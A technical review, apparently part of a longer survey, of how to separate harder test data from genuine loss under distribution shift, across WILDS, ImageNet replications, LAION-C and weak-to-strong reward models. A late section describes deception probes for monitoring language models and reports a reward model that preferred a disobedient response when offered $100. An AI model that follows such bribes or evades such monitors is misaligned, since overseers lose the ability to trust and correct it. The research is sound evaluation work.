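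The wheat detector lost 27.5 points, and about half of that loss was due to the difficulty of the target images. The true share is probably smaller, because only about a quarter of the mixed model's training images came from the target. A better reference model would raise the gap and lower the difficulty by the same amount. Denser planting does not seem to be the main cause of the difficulty, since the source images contain 45 wheat heads on average and the target images 47. The detector also did worst on two sets of photographs from Maricopa in the United States, which have only 23 and 12 heads per image. Koh and colleagues attribute the difficulty there to strong contrast and to heads hidden under leaves.

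Results for individual fields show why accuracy is a poor guide to where retraining would help. On the second Maricopa set, the source-trained detector had an accuracy of 16.0% and the mixed-trained one 34.7%. On one Kansas set, the accuracies were 48.9% and 73.3%. The source-trained detector was about three times as accurate on the Kansas set as on the Maricopa set, but target data would have improved it more in Kansas, by 24.4 points compared with 18.7. In Saskatoon, Canada, the source-trained detector was already at 77.1%, and target data added only 1.2 points.

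The Camelyon17 reference is much weaker, because Koh and colleagues moved only one of the target hospital's ten slides into training, less than 2% of the training data. That alone raised accuracy by 11.9 points, although results varied a lot between training runs. The source score is also too high, because its test images come from the same slides as the training images and neighbouring images overlap, so the model may already have seen part of the same tissue. Both problems make the target look harder than it is. Earlier research on similar slides found that varying the colours during training could close the gap between hospitals, which would not be possible if most of the drop came from the target images being harder to classify.

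In FMoW, the model's worst region is Europe on the source but Africa on the target. The model correctly classified 69.1% of African images from before 2013 but only 32.3% of those from 2016 onwards, a fall of 36.8 points. The 26.0 in the table is smaller because it starts from the source score for Europe. The mixed-trained model scored 48.6% in its worst region, so it scored at least that in Africa. The oracle gap in Africa is therefore at least 16.3 points, and difficulty accounts for at most 20.5 points of the fall.

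RxRx1 has an easier target, so the usual comparison understates the loss from shift, giving 6.0 points instead of 9.9. Koh and colleagues attribute the easier target mainly to a difficult cell type being slightly rarer there. But that cell type's share fell only from 3 of 33 batches to 1 of 14, which could change average accuracy by about two points at most, so the target batches are probably easier in other ways too.

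These gaps measure what target data would add, which may be more than any method could gain from source data alone. Koh and colleagues tried three methods designed for distribution shift, including one that minimizes loss on the worst group. On FMoW, all three had slightly lower worst-region accuracy than ordinary training.

### Shifts that were left out

Koh and colleagues also examined several real shifts that they left out of the benchmark, in most cases because performance fell little or not at all. One dataset covered pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The task was to use what the officer could observe before the stop to predict whether the person had a weapon. The researchers set the threshold so that the model found 60% of all weapons, then measured precision, the share of flagged people who were armed. Precision was 13.5% for Black pedestrians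 and 36.2% for white pedestrians, and it was 7.5% in the Bronx and 22.4% in Manhattan.

Training a separate model for a group did not reduce these disparities. A model trained only on stops in the Bronx had a precision of 7.4% there, and one trained only on stops of Black pedestrians had a precision of 13.1% for that group. Neither improved on a model trained on the same number of stops from everyone, so the oracle gap is about zero for logistic regression with these inputs. Black and Hispanic people also made up more than 90% of the stops, so the training data did not lack examples of them. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the policy, suggest that biased policing may have made the data noisier for some groups. Precision also falls when fewer of the people stopped are armed, and Black people stopped on this suspicion were five times less likely than white people to have a weapon.

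But a small drop doesn't always mean a small gap. A model trained on four categories of Amazon products had an accuracy of 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, shoes and jewellery, which it had never seen. A model trained on clothing reviews reached 83.0%, so the gap was 7.8 points even though the drop was only 0.2. On Yelp, a model trained on reviews from 2006 to 2013 had an accuracy of 71.4% on its training reviews and 76.0% on reviews from later years, but a model trained on the later years was still about three points better on reviews from 2018. Koh and colleagues left both shifts out of WILDS because most of the gaps were modest, and they warn that the reference models for the product categories often had less training data than the model they were compared with.

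The most striking contrast comes from a genetics dataset left out of WILDS for other reasons, including unstable training and large differences in difficulty. The task was to predict where the protein MAX binds to DNA in a cell type absent from the training data. Here the researchers could train a reference model on the target cell type alone. The scores are average precision, in percent.

| Target cell type | Trained model on source | Target-trained reference | Trained model on target | Drop | Oracle gap |
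|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM12878 | 69.2 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 22.9 | 2.9 |
| K562 | 59.2 | 75.9 | 63.6 | −4.4 | 12.3 |

On GM12878, the score fell by almost 23 points, yet training on the target would have recovered fewer than three of them. On K562, the score rose, but the model was more than 12 points below the reference. As in the fake-news example, part of the difference in difficulty comes from the measure, because binding sites are about a third as common in GM12878 as in K562.

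This creates a problem for a benchmark that admits only shifts with a visible drop. Koh and colleagues excluded BDD100K, a driving dataset, partly because accuracy at recognizing the objects in an image rose from 87.1% on images from all times of day to 89.7% on images taken outside daylight hours. They report no target-trained model for this shift, so the easier images could be masking a gap. Any gap is probably small, since about half the training images were also taken outside daylight hours.

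### Later models and later benchmarks

Scores on these datasets have risen since 2021. *AutoFT* (2024) used a large pretrained image model to improve on the previous best target scores by 6.0 points on iWildCam and 1.5 points on FMoW's worst region. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) starts from a smaller version of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures, and adapts it with a few examples from the target. It reaches 39.2 on iWildCam, compared with 31.0 in 2021, and on FMoW 46.5% in the worst region and 59.0% overall, compared with 32.3% and 53.0%.

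The CLIP model's overall FMoW score is about 1.5 percentage points above the 57.4% of the mixed-trained reference from 2021. The CLIP model may still have an oracle gap, because it is from a different class of models with much more pretraining, and its own oracle is presumably better too. To measure that gap, researchers would have to train the same CLIP model with target data.

Recent work often reports only a source score and a target score. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives FMoW accuracy over all regions for the source but worst-region accuracy for the target. For the 2021 model, the difference between these two scores would be 27.4 points, which combines the effects of the shift, the change in difficulty and the change of measure.

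Newer benchmarks address other questions. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects 29 shifted datasets, six of them from WILDS, and 1,444 models trained on source data. It tests methods that predict a model's target performance from unlabelled inputs. Even a perfect prediction would give only the target accuracy, not the oracle gap. *SIMSHIFT* (2025) is a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for physical simulations. It grades its shifts as easy, medium or hard and checks the grades by measuring the distance between source and target outputs. That distance does not show how well a model trained on target data would perform.

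*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that forecast movement, divides an existing collection into "seen" and "unseen" scenarios. Both sets have the same data format and quality, but the unseen scenarios come from the tail of the collection and may be harder for any model. The benchmark trains and validates its models only on seen scenarios, so it has no target-trained reference. Researchers could make a mixed-to-test comparison without new data by moving half of the unseen scenarios into the training set and testing on the rest.

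## Image classifiers on new ImageNet test sets

ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and for about a decade researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on one fixed set of its pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure, and every classifier they tried did worse on it. The new set has ten images per class, too few to train a good reference model. They also tried training on part of a new test set, which did not explain the fall, but so few images would hardly change a large network. To judge how much of the fall a better classifier could have avoided, researchers have compared classifiers with people and with trend lines fitted to other models.

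### Rebuilding the test set

Recht and colleagues collected candidate pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original ImageNet, and chose pictures uploaded in a similar period. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 pictures with the name and definition of a class, and asked them to select every picture containing an object of that class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it, with at least ten workers per image. The grids also included original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could match the two sets by selection frequency. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range.

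Accuracy fell by about 12 points on average on the new test set. AlexNet, an early neural network, went from 56.5% to 44.0%, the widely used ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the best model from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images in the set, chance could account for about one point of the drop. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones, and the fitted line was new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2. This is evidence against the drop coming from years of tuning models to do well on the old test set, since later models had been tuned more. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have lowered every model's accuracy on the new set by about the same amount.

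### Harder images, biased matching or fragile models

The same pool of candidates also yielded two other test sets, with different rules for choosing images.

| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

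Recht and colleagues reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels, yet accuracy varied by 14 points between them. They concluded that the classifiers could not generalize to slightly harder images. But it was unclear why the matched set would be harder, because the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason in the matching itself. They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand also lands heads each time. That coin looks rigged, but another ten flips would almost certainly show that it isn't. Ten crowd workers also give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable a picture is. The Flickr pool contained many confusing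 pictures, whereas the makers of ImageNet had already filtered theirs, so a high score was more likely to be luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet picture.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the candidate pool, and $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ in ImageNet. If $n$ workers rate each picture, the matched set is a mixture:

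$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the matched set is no better than the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers rate each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder after all. When they repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' data with five workers per picture instead of ten, accuracy fell by 14 points instead of 12, as expected if the explanation is right.

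They also estimated accuracy as if the new pictures had matched the old ones in true selection frequency. Using the 40-worker ratings directly reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7, and a statistical model of the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. The slope of the line fell to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the better models no longer clearly lost less accuracy. This weakens the evidence against tuning.

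Harder images and biased matching are therefore largely the same explanation, because the bias let the harder images in. The other 3.6 points may reflect fragile models, tuning or further bias. Engstrom and colleagues point out that two groups of annotators, years apart, had approved the original images, while only one group had approved the new ones.

The 8.1 points attributed to selection frequency may not reflect intrinsic difficulty. Selection frequency measures how readily crowd workers recognise a picture, and a better classifier might correctly classify pictures that workers find hard to recognise. If training on more unusual views would fix the errors, they are part of the loss from shift. Separating that loss from intrinsic difficulty requires testing another predictor on the same images.

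### People as the reference

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested five people, all co-authors of the paper. They practised on original ImageNet pictures but not on the new set. They then labelled 1,000 pictures from each set in shuffled order, without knowing which set a picture came from. They could consult a labelling guide and 100 training pictures per class, and spent a median of 26 seconds on each picture. About a fifth of ImageNet pictures have more than one correct label (such as a desk with a laptop on it), so the researchers accepted any correct answer from both people and models.

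| | Original set, % | New set, % | Fall, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

No labeller's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. Labellers A, B and C had reviewed the test pictures more than six months earlier and might have remembered some, but D and E had never seen them and did about as well. With 1,000 pictures per set, each person's change has a margin of error of about two points, so a small real drop is possible.

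This can be true even though crowd workers selected the new pictures less often. The workers skimmed grids of 48 pictures, while the labellers could study each one, and a picture that is confusing at a glance can still contain everything needed to classify it.

The labellers' accuracy sets a lower limit on the oracle's. Labeller C was right on 96.7% of the new pictures, so the best possible predictor from the picture alone must do at least about that well. FixRes, the best model in the study, therefore has a gap of at least seven points on the new set. On the original set, the same comparison with labeller E gives a gap of about two points. The difference points to real fragility, but it doesn't show that a network could close the gap on the new set with the training data available in 2020, because people have had a lifetime of seeing objects.

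Human accuracy is not an upper limit for models. All five labellers got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, and all 72 models in the study got the same 27 wrong. Only two pictures were in both groups, so at least one person or model labelled each of the other 1,998 correctly. Models also caught up with the best labeller on the original set. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that the best models exceed 97% accuracy when any correct label counts, and its reviewers found that nearly half of the remaining answers marked wrong were correct. Once a model is as accurate as people, comparing it with them shows no gap, even if a better model is possible.

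### What the trend line absorbs

The other substitute for an oracle is a line fitted to ordinary models. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 models trained on ImageNet without special robustness methods, and it fits almost perfectly on the new ImageNet set. A model's effective robustness is its height above this line, in points of accuracy. NoisyStudent, which was also trained on 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points on the new set. An ordinary model with the same score on the old set would have lost 8.6, so NoisyStudent has an effective robustness of 1.1 points. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points, so extra data doesn't always improve effective robustness.

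Taori and colleagues assume that a better model could recover most of the other 7.5 points, because people checked the labels and an ideal classifier should do about equally well on both sets. The human results support this assumption, but the 14-point spread between the three new test sets shows that checked labels alone don't make two sets equally hard for classifiers.

A model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration helps to show what the line can't reveal. Suppose the difficulty of the images in a set follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a classifier with skill $s$ gets an image of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

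$$A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ falls by the same amount for every classifier. For ResNet-152, it fell by 0.34. The same drop would give AlexNet an accuracy of 42.9% and the best model 72.8%, close to their actual accuracies of 44.0% and 72.2%. Harder images alone could therefore produce the trend line.

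A loss from shift that all the models share could also explain this result. Suppose every classifier trained on the old distribution loses skill $\delta$ on the new images, whose mean difficulty is $\mu_2$. A classifier with skill $s$ on the old distribution then has accuracy $\Phi\big((s-\delta-\mu_2)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}\big)$ on the new images. This accuracy depends on $\delta$ and $\mu_2$ only through their sum, so testing more classifiers of the same kind can't separate the two. A model of equal skill trained on the new distribution would not lose $\delta$. ResNet-152 is almost exactly on the line, and under these assumptions its oracle gap depends entirely on how the 0.34 divides between $\delta$ and $\mu_2$.

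| Part of the shift due to harder images | Reference trained on the new distribution, % | ResNet-152, % | Oracle gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.0 | 67.0 | 0 |
| Half | 72.9 | 67.0 | 5.9 |
| None | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |

Every row is consistent with zero effective robustness. The line already reflects both the difficulty of the images and any weakness that ordinary models share, so effective robustness measures only how far one model's accuracy is from that line.

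### When the training data is the web

Choosing a source test set for the trend line was simple when everyone trained on ImageNet, but CLIP models are trained on images from the web. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* shows that the choice of source test can reverse which models appear more robust. CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr images, appear more robust than ImageNet models when ImageNet is the source test, but most ImageNet models appear more robust when the source test is drawn from YFCC. In each case, the models trained on other data score poorly on the source test, so the trend line predicts lower accuracy for them on the shifted test, which is easier to exceed. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found that even CLIP models follow separate trends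 when trained on two different web collections, and neither collection was always better.

Training on web pictures can also make a shifted test familiar to a model. ImageNet-C, a popular robustness test, adds blur, noise and similar damage to ImageNet pictures. Such damage is common on the web, so a high score may only mean that the model saw it in training. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that should be rare in web pictures, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The task has 16 broad classes.

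To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, they fine-tuned a large web-trained network on more than 336,000 distorted training images. The fine-tuned network can serve as a trained reference, which the ImageNet replication lacked. Before fine-tuning, the network scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures. Each drop from that score can be split into the loss that remains after fine-tuning and the loss that fine-tuning removes. Four of the six distortions are shown here.

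| Distortion | Before fine-tuning, % | After, % | Drop | Change in difficulty | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 54.6 | 19.2 | 35.4 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 48.6 | 6.2 | 42.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 11.6 | 2.0 | 9.6 |

Stickers lower the network's score by 27 points more than vertical lines do, but training on the distortion would recover about the same amount for both. Li, Klein and colleagues treat the fine-tuned scores as an upper limit for ordinary models, though another network or more training could score higher.

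Human accuracy would have been a poor reference here. Nineteen students also classified distorted pictures, with 2.5 seconds to view each. The best models roughly matched the best student on mosaics and vertical lines, and did far better on stickers and luminance checkerboards.

### Groups of images where the trend reverses

A rising trend line describes the average over the target, so what improves accuracy on the source may not help on a large part of the target. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 classifiers per dataset and recorded which target images each one got right. They then searched for a subset of images on which classifiers with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy, and checked the result on classifiers not used in the search.

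The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 for chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of those images, about three quarters of the total. For animals photographed by an automatic camera at a new location, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 of the 6,122 images. Difficulty doesn't explain the reversal, because the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong.

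If the trend reverses, so that classifiers with lower source accuracy do better on some group of images, the best source model falls short of the oracle on that group by at least the difference in accuracy. A trend in which accuracy on the group rises with source accuracy doesn't show whether there is a gap, because all the models may share the same weakness.

The subsets are harder to use than this suggests, because the search picks images by how the models performed on them, and a hospital may not be able to recognise such a group in advance. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had a label for miscellaneous findings in the lining of the lungs, modestly more than the 61% overall. The reversal also disappeared for vision-language models used without further training, whose correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against calling these models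 robust, because both sets of images may be new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (2022) had already reported reversals on the tumour slides of Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the usual rising line to the benchmarks, because misleading cues don't change enough in their target data to hurt classifiers that rely on them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates such a cue with cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. A classifier trained on these photographs may learn to recognise the background, and it will still score well if the test cows also stand on grass.

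Whether relying on the background is a flaw depends on where people will use the classifier. If nearly all the cows in the target images are on grass, the background is useful evidence, and the oracle for that target uses it too. For a target with cows on beaches, relying on the background creates a gap to the oracle that the benchmark could not have revealed.

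## Reward models and deception probes for language models

Developers use classifiers to train language models and to monitor them. A reward model scores responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train a language model towards responses that people prefer. A linear probe is a simple classifier whose inputs are a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. A deception probe uses these activations to estimate whether the model is lying. Reward models and deception probes both learn from cases that people can label, and developers then rely on them in cases that people haven't labelled.

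People may be unable to judge the work of a model more capable than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels data, and a larger model learns from those labels. Because the correct labels exist in these experiments, researchers can also train the larger model on them and use the result as a reference.

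### Moving a reward model between preference datasets

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested weak-to-strong reward models on preferences from other sources. It used six datasets in which each prompt has two responses and a label for the better one. HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback are about helpfulness, while Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL are about harmlessness. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher, so guessing gets 50%.

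For each dataset, a small model (the weak teacher) learned from the correct, or "gold", labels on half of the training data and then labelled the other half. A larger model (the student) learned from those labels. The strong ceiling is a model of the student's size that learned from gold labels. Le and colleagues did this with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models of 1.7 and 8 billion, and tested each model on all three datasets in its category. The datasets differ in several ways. For example, HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long as Anthropic Helpful's, and its preferences come from human annotators, while UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4.

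Their target-ceiling gap for a student $f$ is

$$A_t(g_t)-A_t(f),$$

where $A_t$ is accuracy on the target dataset and $g_t$ is the strong ceiling trained there. This is an oracle gap with the ceiling as trained reference. It is also the test-to-test comparison that the WILDS datasets were too small for.

The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 without any special method had an accuracy of 75.7% there and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, not much better than guessing. The ceilings for the two datasets are 79.3% and 72.6%, so 6.7 of the 21.3 points it lost come from Anthropic Helpful being harder. The student was 3.6 points below the ceiling at home and 18.2 points below it on the target, which makes the loss from shift 14.6 points. The same calculation for other Llama students gives very different splits. (Differences come from unrounded accuracies.)

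| Source and target | Accuracy at home | Accuracy on target | Drop | Change in difficulty | Loss from shift | Gap on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful | 75.7 | 54.4 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 18.2 |
| RAIL to Anthropic Harmless | 90.2 | 71.1 | 19.2 | 18.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful to UltraFeedback | 72.6 | 70.5 | 2.1 | −4.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Anthropic Harmless to RAIL | 73.1 | 88.5 | −15.4 | −18.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
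| Anthropic Harmless to PKU-SafeRLHF | 73.1 | 92.7 | −19.6 | −16.7 | −2.9 | −3.4 |

The students in the first two rows lost about the same amount of accuracy. The HelpSteer3 student would have gained 18 points from training on the target, but the RAIL student would have gained only 1.5.

Loss from shift can mislead when a model fits its source badly. In a method called SEAM, the strong model writes rationales for judging each pair and the weak model then chooses the label. The Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 had an accuracy of 58.4% on HelpSteer3 and 62.9% on Anthropic Helpful. Its loss from shift is about −11 points, but only because it was 21 points below the ceiling on HelpSteer3 and almost 10 points below on Anthropic Helpful. The gap on Anthropic Helpful is the smallest of the four methods in the study, but few people would want a reward model that does so badly on its own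 training distribution.

A gap in accuracy on pairs also affects how well a reward model chooses among several responses. Le and colleagues had the Llama reward models pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The plain student trained on HelpSteer3 picked correctly 45.2% of the time, and the one trained on UltraFeedback did so 53.6% of the time. This 8.4-point gap is somewhat larger than the 6.8-point gap between the same two models on pairs.

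### Wrong labels or the wrong preferences

A student may fall short on the target because its teacher made mistakes, or because the source preferences don't carry over. Le and colleagues separate the two by adding a third model, $g_s$, which learned from gold labels on the source:

$$A_t(g_t)-A_t(f)=\big[A_t(g_t)-A_t(g_s)\big]+\big[A_t(g_s)-A_t(f)\big].$$

The Llama model trained on gold HelpSteer3 labels scores 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, so about 11.7 points of the student's 18.2-point gap would remain even if the teacher had made no mistakes, and 6.6 come from the teacher's labels.

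Over all 24 transfers, the part of the gap that remains with gold labels averages 5.22 points. Weak labels add 1.15 points for plain training and 1.05 for training that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. They add 2.83 points for SEAM, but only 0.23 for ANCHOR, the method Le and colleagues propose. ANCHOR penalizes the student when its internal representations of a response move far from those of the original pretrained model. In the HelpSteer3 example, it raises accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, slightly above the model with gold source labels. This removes the loss from weak labels but leaves a gap of 11.5 points, which better labels for HelpSteer3 would probably not close. Even gold labels could do harm for Qwen, where the large model trained on them scored 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, a point less than its small teacher.

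The study's main results compare students with their weak teachers on the target. By that measure, the plain Llama student is a modest success on Anthropic Helpful, because its teacher scored only 53.0%. The comparison does not show that a model of the student's size could score 18 points higher than the student did.

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels damages representations that would have been useful on other datasets. To test this, they froze each Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a new linear classifier to its representations, using gold HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, this classifier scored 55.1% for the plain student and 60.0% for ANCHOR. The difference is consistent with their suspicion, but they did not fit a classifier with Anthropic Helpful labels, which would show whether the plain student had lost the information or used it badly.

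### A reference that transferred models beat

The last row of the table has a negative gap. The student trained on Anthropic Harmless scored 92.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the ceiling trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%. Even the 1-billion-parameter teacher from Anthropic Harmless did better than this ceiling, with 90.8%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on gold RAIL labels scored highest, with 96.5%.

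The oracle for PKU-SafeRLHF must therefore have an accuracy of at least 96.5%. Measured against that, the Anthropic Harmless student has a gap of at least 3.8 points instead of −3.4, and the supposed ceiling is at least 7.2 points below the oracle on its own dataset. (Negative gaps can have other causes, as with the electrocardiograms discussed later.)

The gold labels or the training run seem likely to be at fault, because the plain student trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF teacher's labels also scored above the ceiling, at 90.8%. Too little training data can't be the explanation, since a student's half of PKU-SafeRLHF has 13,437 pairs and a student's half of RAIL has only 3,931.

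*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) suggests another possible reason. It trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended on how well the training comparisons covered the test comparisons, and on the gap between the model's scores for good and bad responses. Training on a source with clear-cut preferences could therefore, in principle, give higher accuracy on a target than training on the target's own ambiguous pairs.

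The weak reference also lowers the average gap. The part of the gap that remains with gold labels averages −5.8 points for the four transfers to PKU-SafeRLHF and 7.4 for the other 20. Using the RAIL-trained models as the reference for PKU-SafeRLHF raises the overall average from 5.2 to 6.4 points. All four methods' gaps rise by the same 1.2 points, so their order doesn't change.

### A reference that learns too much

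Training on the target can also produce a reference that is too good for its purpose. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models on 69 shifts, such as from easy puzzles to hard ones or from programming to history. The aim was to measure how much of a model's existing capability training on the source brings out. The reference, "target-tuned capability", is the accuracy of the same base model after tuning on the target with the best of seven methods.

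Clymer and colleagues found two problems with using a model tuned on the target as the reference. Tuning on the target can teach the model new skills, so the reference may include abilities that the source-trained model never had. They therefore used at most 650 target examples. The target may also contain cues that give the answers away. In their tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), certain prompts always went with certain correct answers, so a model tuned on that data could learn to recognise the prompts. For such targets, they trained and tested the reference on a cleaned version without the cue.

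An oracle predictor could use the giveaway prompts, just as it could use the grass behind the cows. But Clymer and colleagues wanted a reference for judging whether a response follows instructions, so they had to remove patterns that would not hold elsewhere.

For LLaMA-30B, an early open model, the reference was close to 100% on most targets, so the difficulty of the targets explains few of the failures. Training on programming questions gave 84% accuracy on American history, 87% of what the reference achieved. But on targets designed to expose mistaken generalization, the reward model could prefer a disobedient response if the prompt offered \$100 for disobeying. Across all the shifts, it chose correctly on 66% of target examples. It agreed more often, on 70%, with a rule that picks the response to which the untuned model assigns higher probability.

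A tuning method that produces a strong reference may still transfer badly. On the 15 shifts that Clymer and colleagues selected as a benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning with a small set of added weights reached an average accuracy of 94% when it used target data. Mass mean shift, which uses the difference between the average activations for good and bad responses, reached 86%. With source data alone, however, mass mean shift improved on the untuned model by 12% of the reference accuracy, and fine-tuning by 4%. Matching the reference would have been an improvement of 48%.

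Clymer and colleagues report "elicitation", the target accuracy divided by the reference accuracy. Guessing between two responses therefore gives an elicitation of at least 50%. The formula also assumes that the reference is correct on every example where the source-trained model is correct. This assumption fails for the Anthropic Harmless student on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the ratio would be 104%.

### Performance gap recovered

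The most common measure in weak-to-strong research is also a ratio. Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR) as the share of the distance from weak teacher to strong ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{A_{\text{student}}-A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{teacher}}}.$$

A student no better than its teacher has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. Burns and colleagues used language models from the GPT-4 family, with training and test data from the same distribution. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when training also rewarded confident predictions. For ChatGPT's reward model, students trained without special methods usually recovered only about 10%.

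Rearranging the definition gives the student's distance from the ceiling:

$$A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{student}}=(1-\text{PGR})\,(A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{teacher}}).$$

The same PGR can therefore occur with a large or small gap, depending on how weak the teacher is. In the examples below, the SciQ results are from Lang, Huang and Li (2026), *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The MedQA and iWildCam results are from Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, and the last row is from Le and colleagues.

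| Task | Teacher, % | Student, % | Ceiling, % | PGR, % | Gap to ceiling, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions), weaker teacher | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.4 | 46 | 15.5 |
| SciQ, stronger teacher | 83.8 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 45 | 5.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams), 7-billion-parameter student | 25.7 | 26.5 | 27.6 | 43 | 1.1 |
| MedQA, 70-billion-parameter student | 25.7 | 27.7 | 36.4 | 19 | 8.6 |
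| iWildCam (animal photographs) | 43.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 | 16 | 42.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen student | 87.97 | 89.20 | 88.05 | 1,537.5 | −1.15 |

The two SciQ students have nearly the same PGR, but one is three times as far from the ceiling. On MedQA, the larger student is more accurate than the smaller one, but its PGR is less than half as high because its ceiling is also higher. The iWildCam student gained nine points over its teacher, more than ten times the gain of the smaller MedQA student, but has the lowest PGR in the table.

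In the last row, the ceiling is only 0.08 points above the teacher. The student, trained with the confidence method, is 1.23 points above the teacher, so its PGR is 1.23 divided by 0.08, or 1,537.5%. The test set has 1,222 pairs, so the ceiling beat the teacher by a single pair. If the ceiling had got two more pairs wrong, the PGR would have been about −1,500%. Chance could easily cause such a change, since the standard deviations of these accuracies between training runs were 0.4 to 0.8 points. SEAM's PGR on the same dataset was 4,200%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the measure invalid when the teacher does better than the ceiling, but that rule would not have excluded this result, because the teacher was just below the ceiling.

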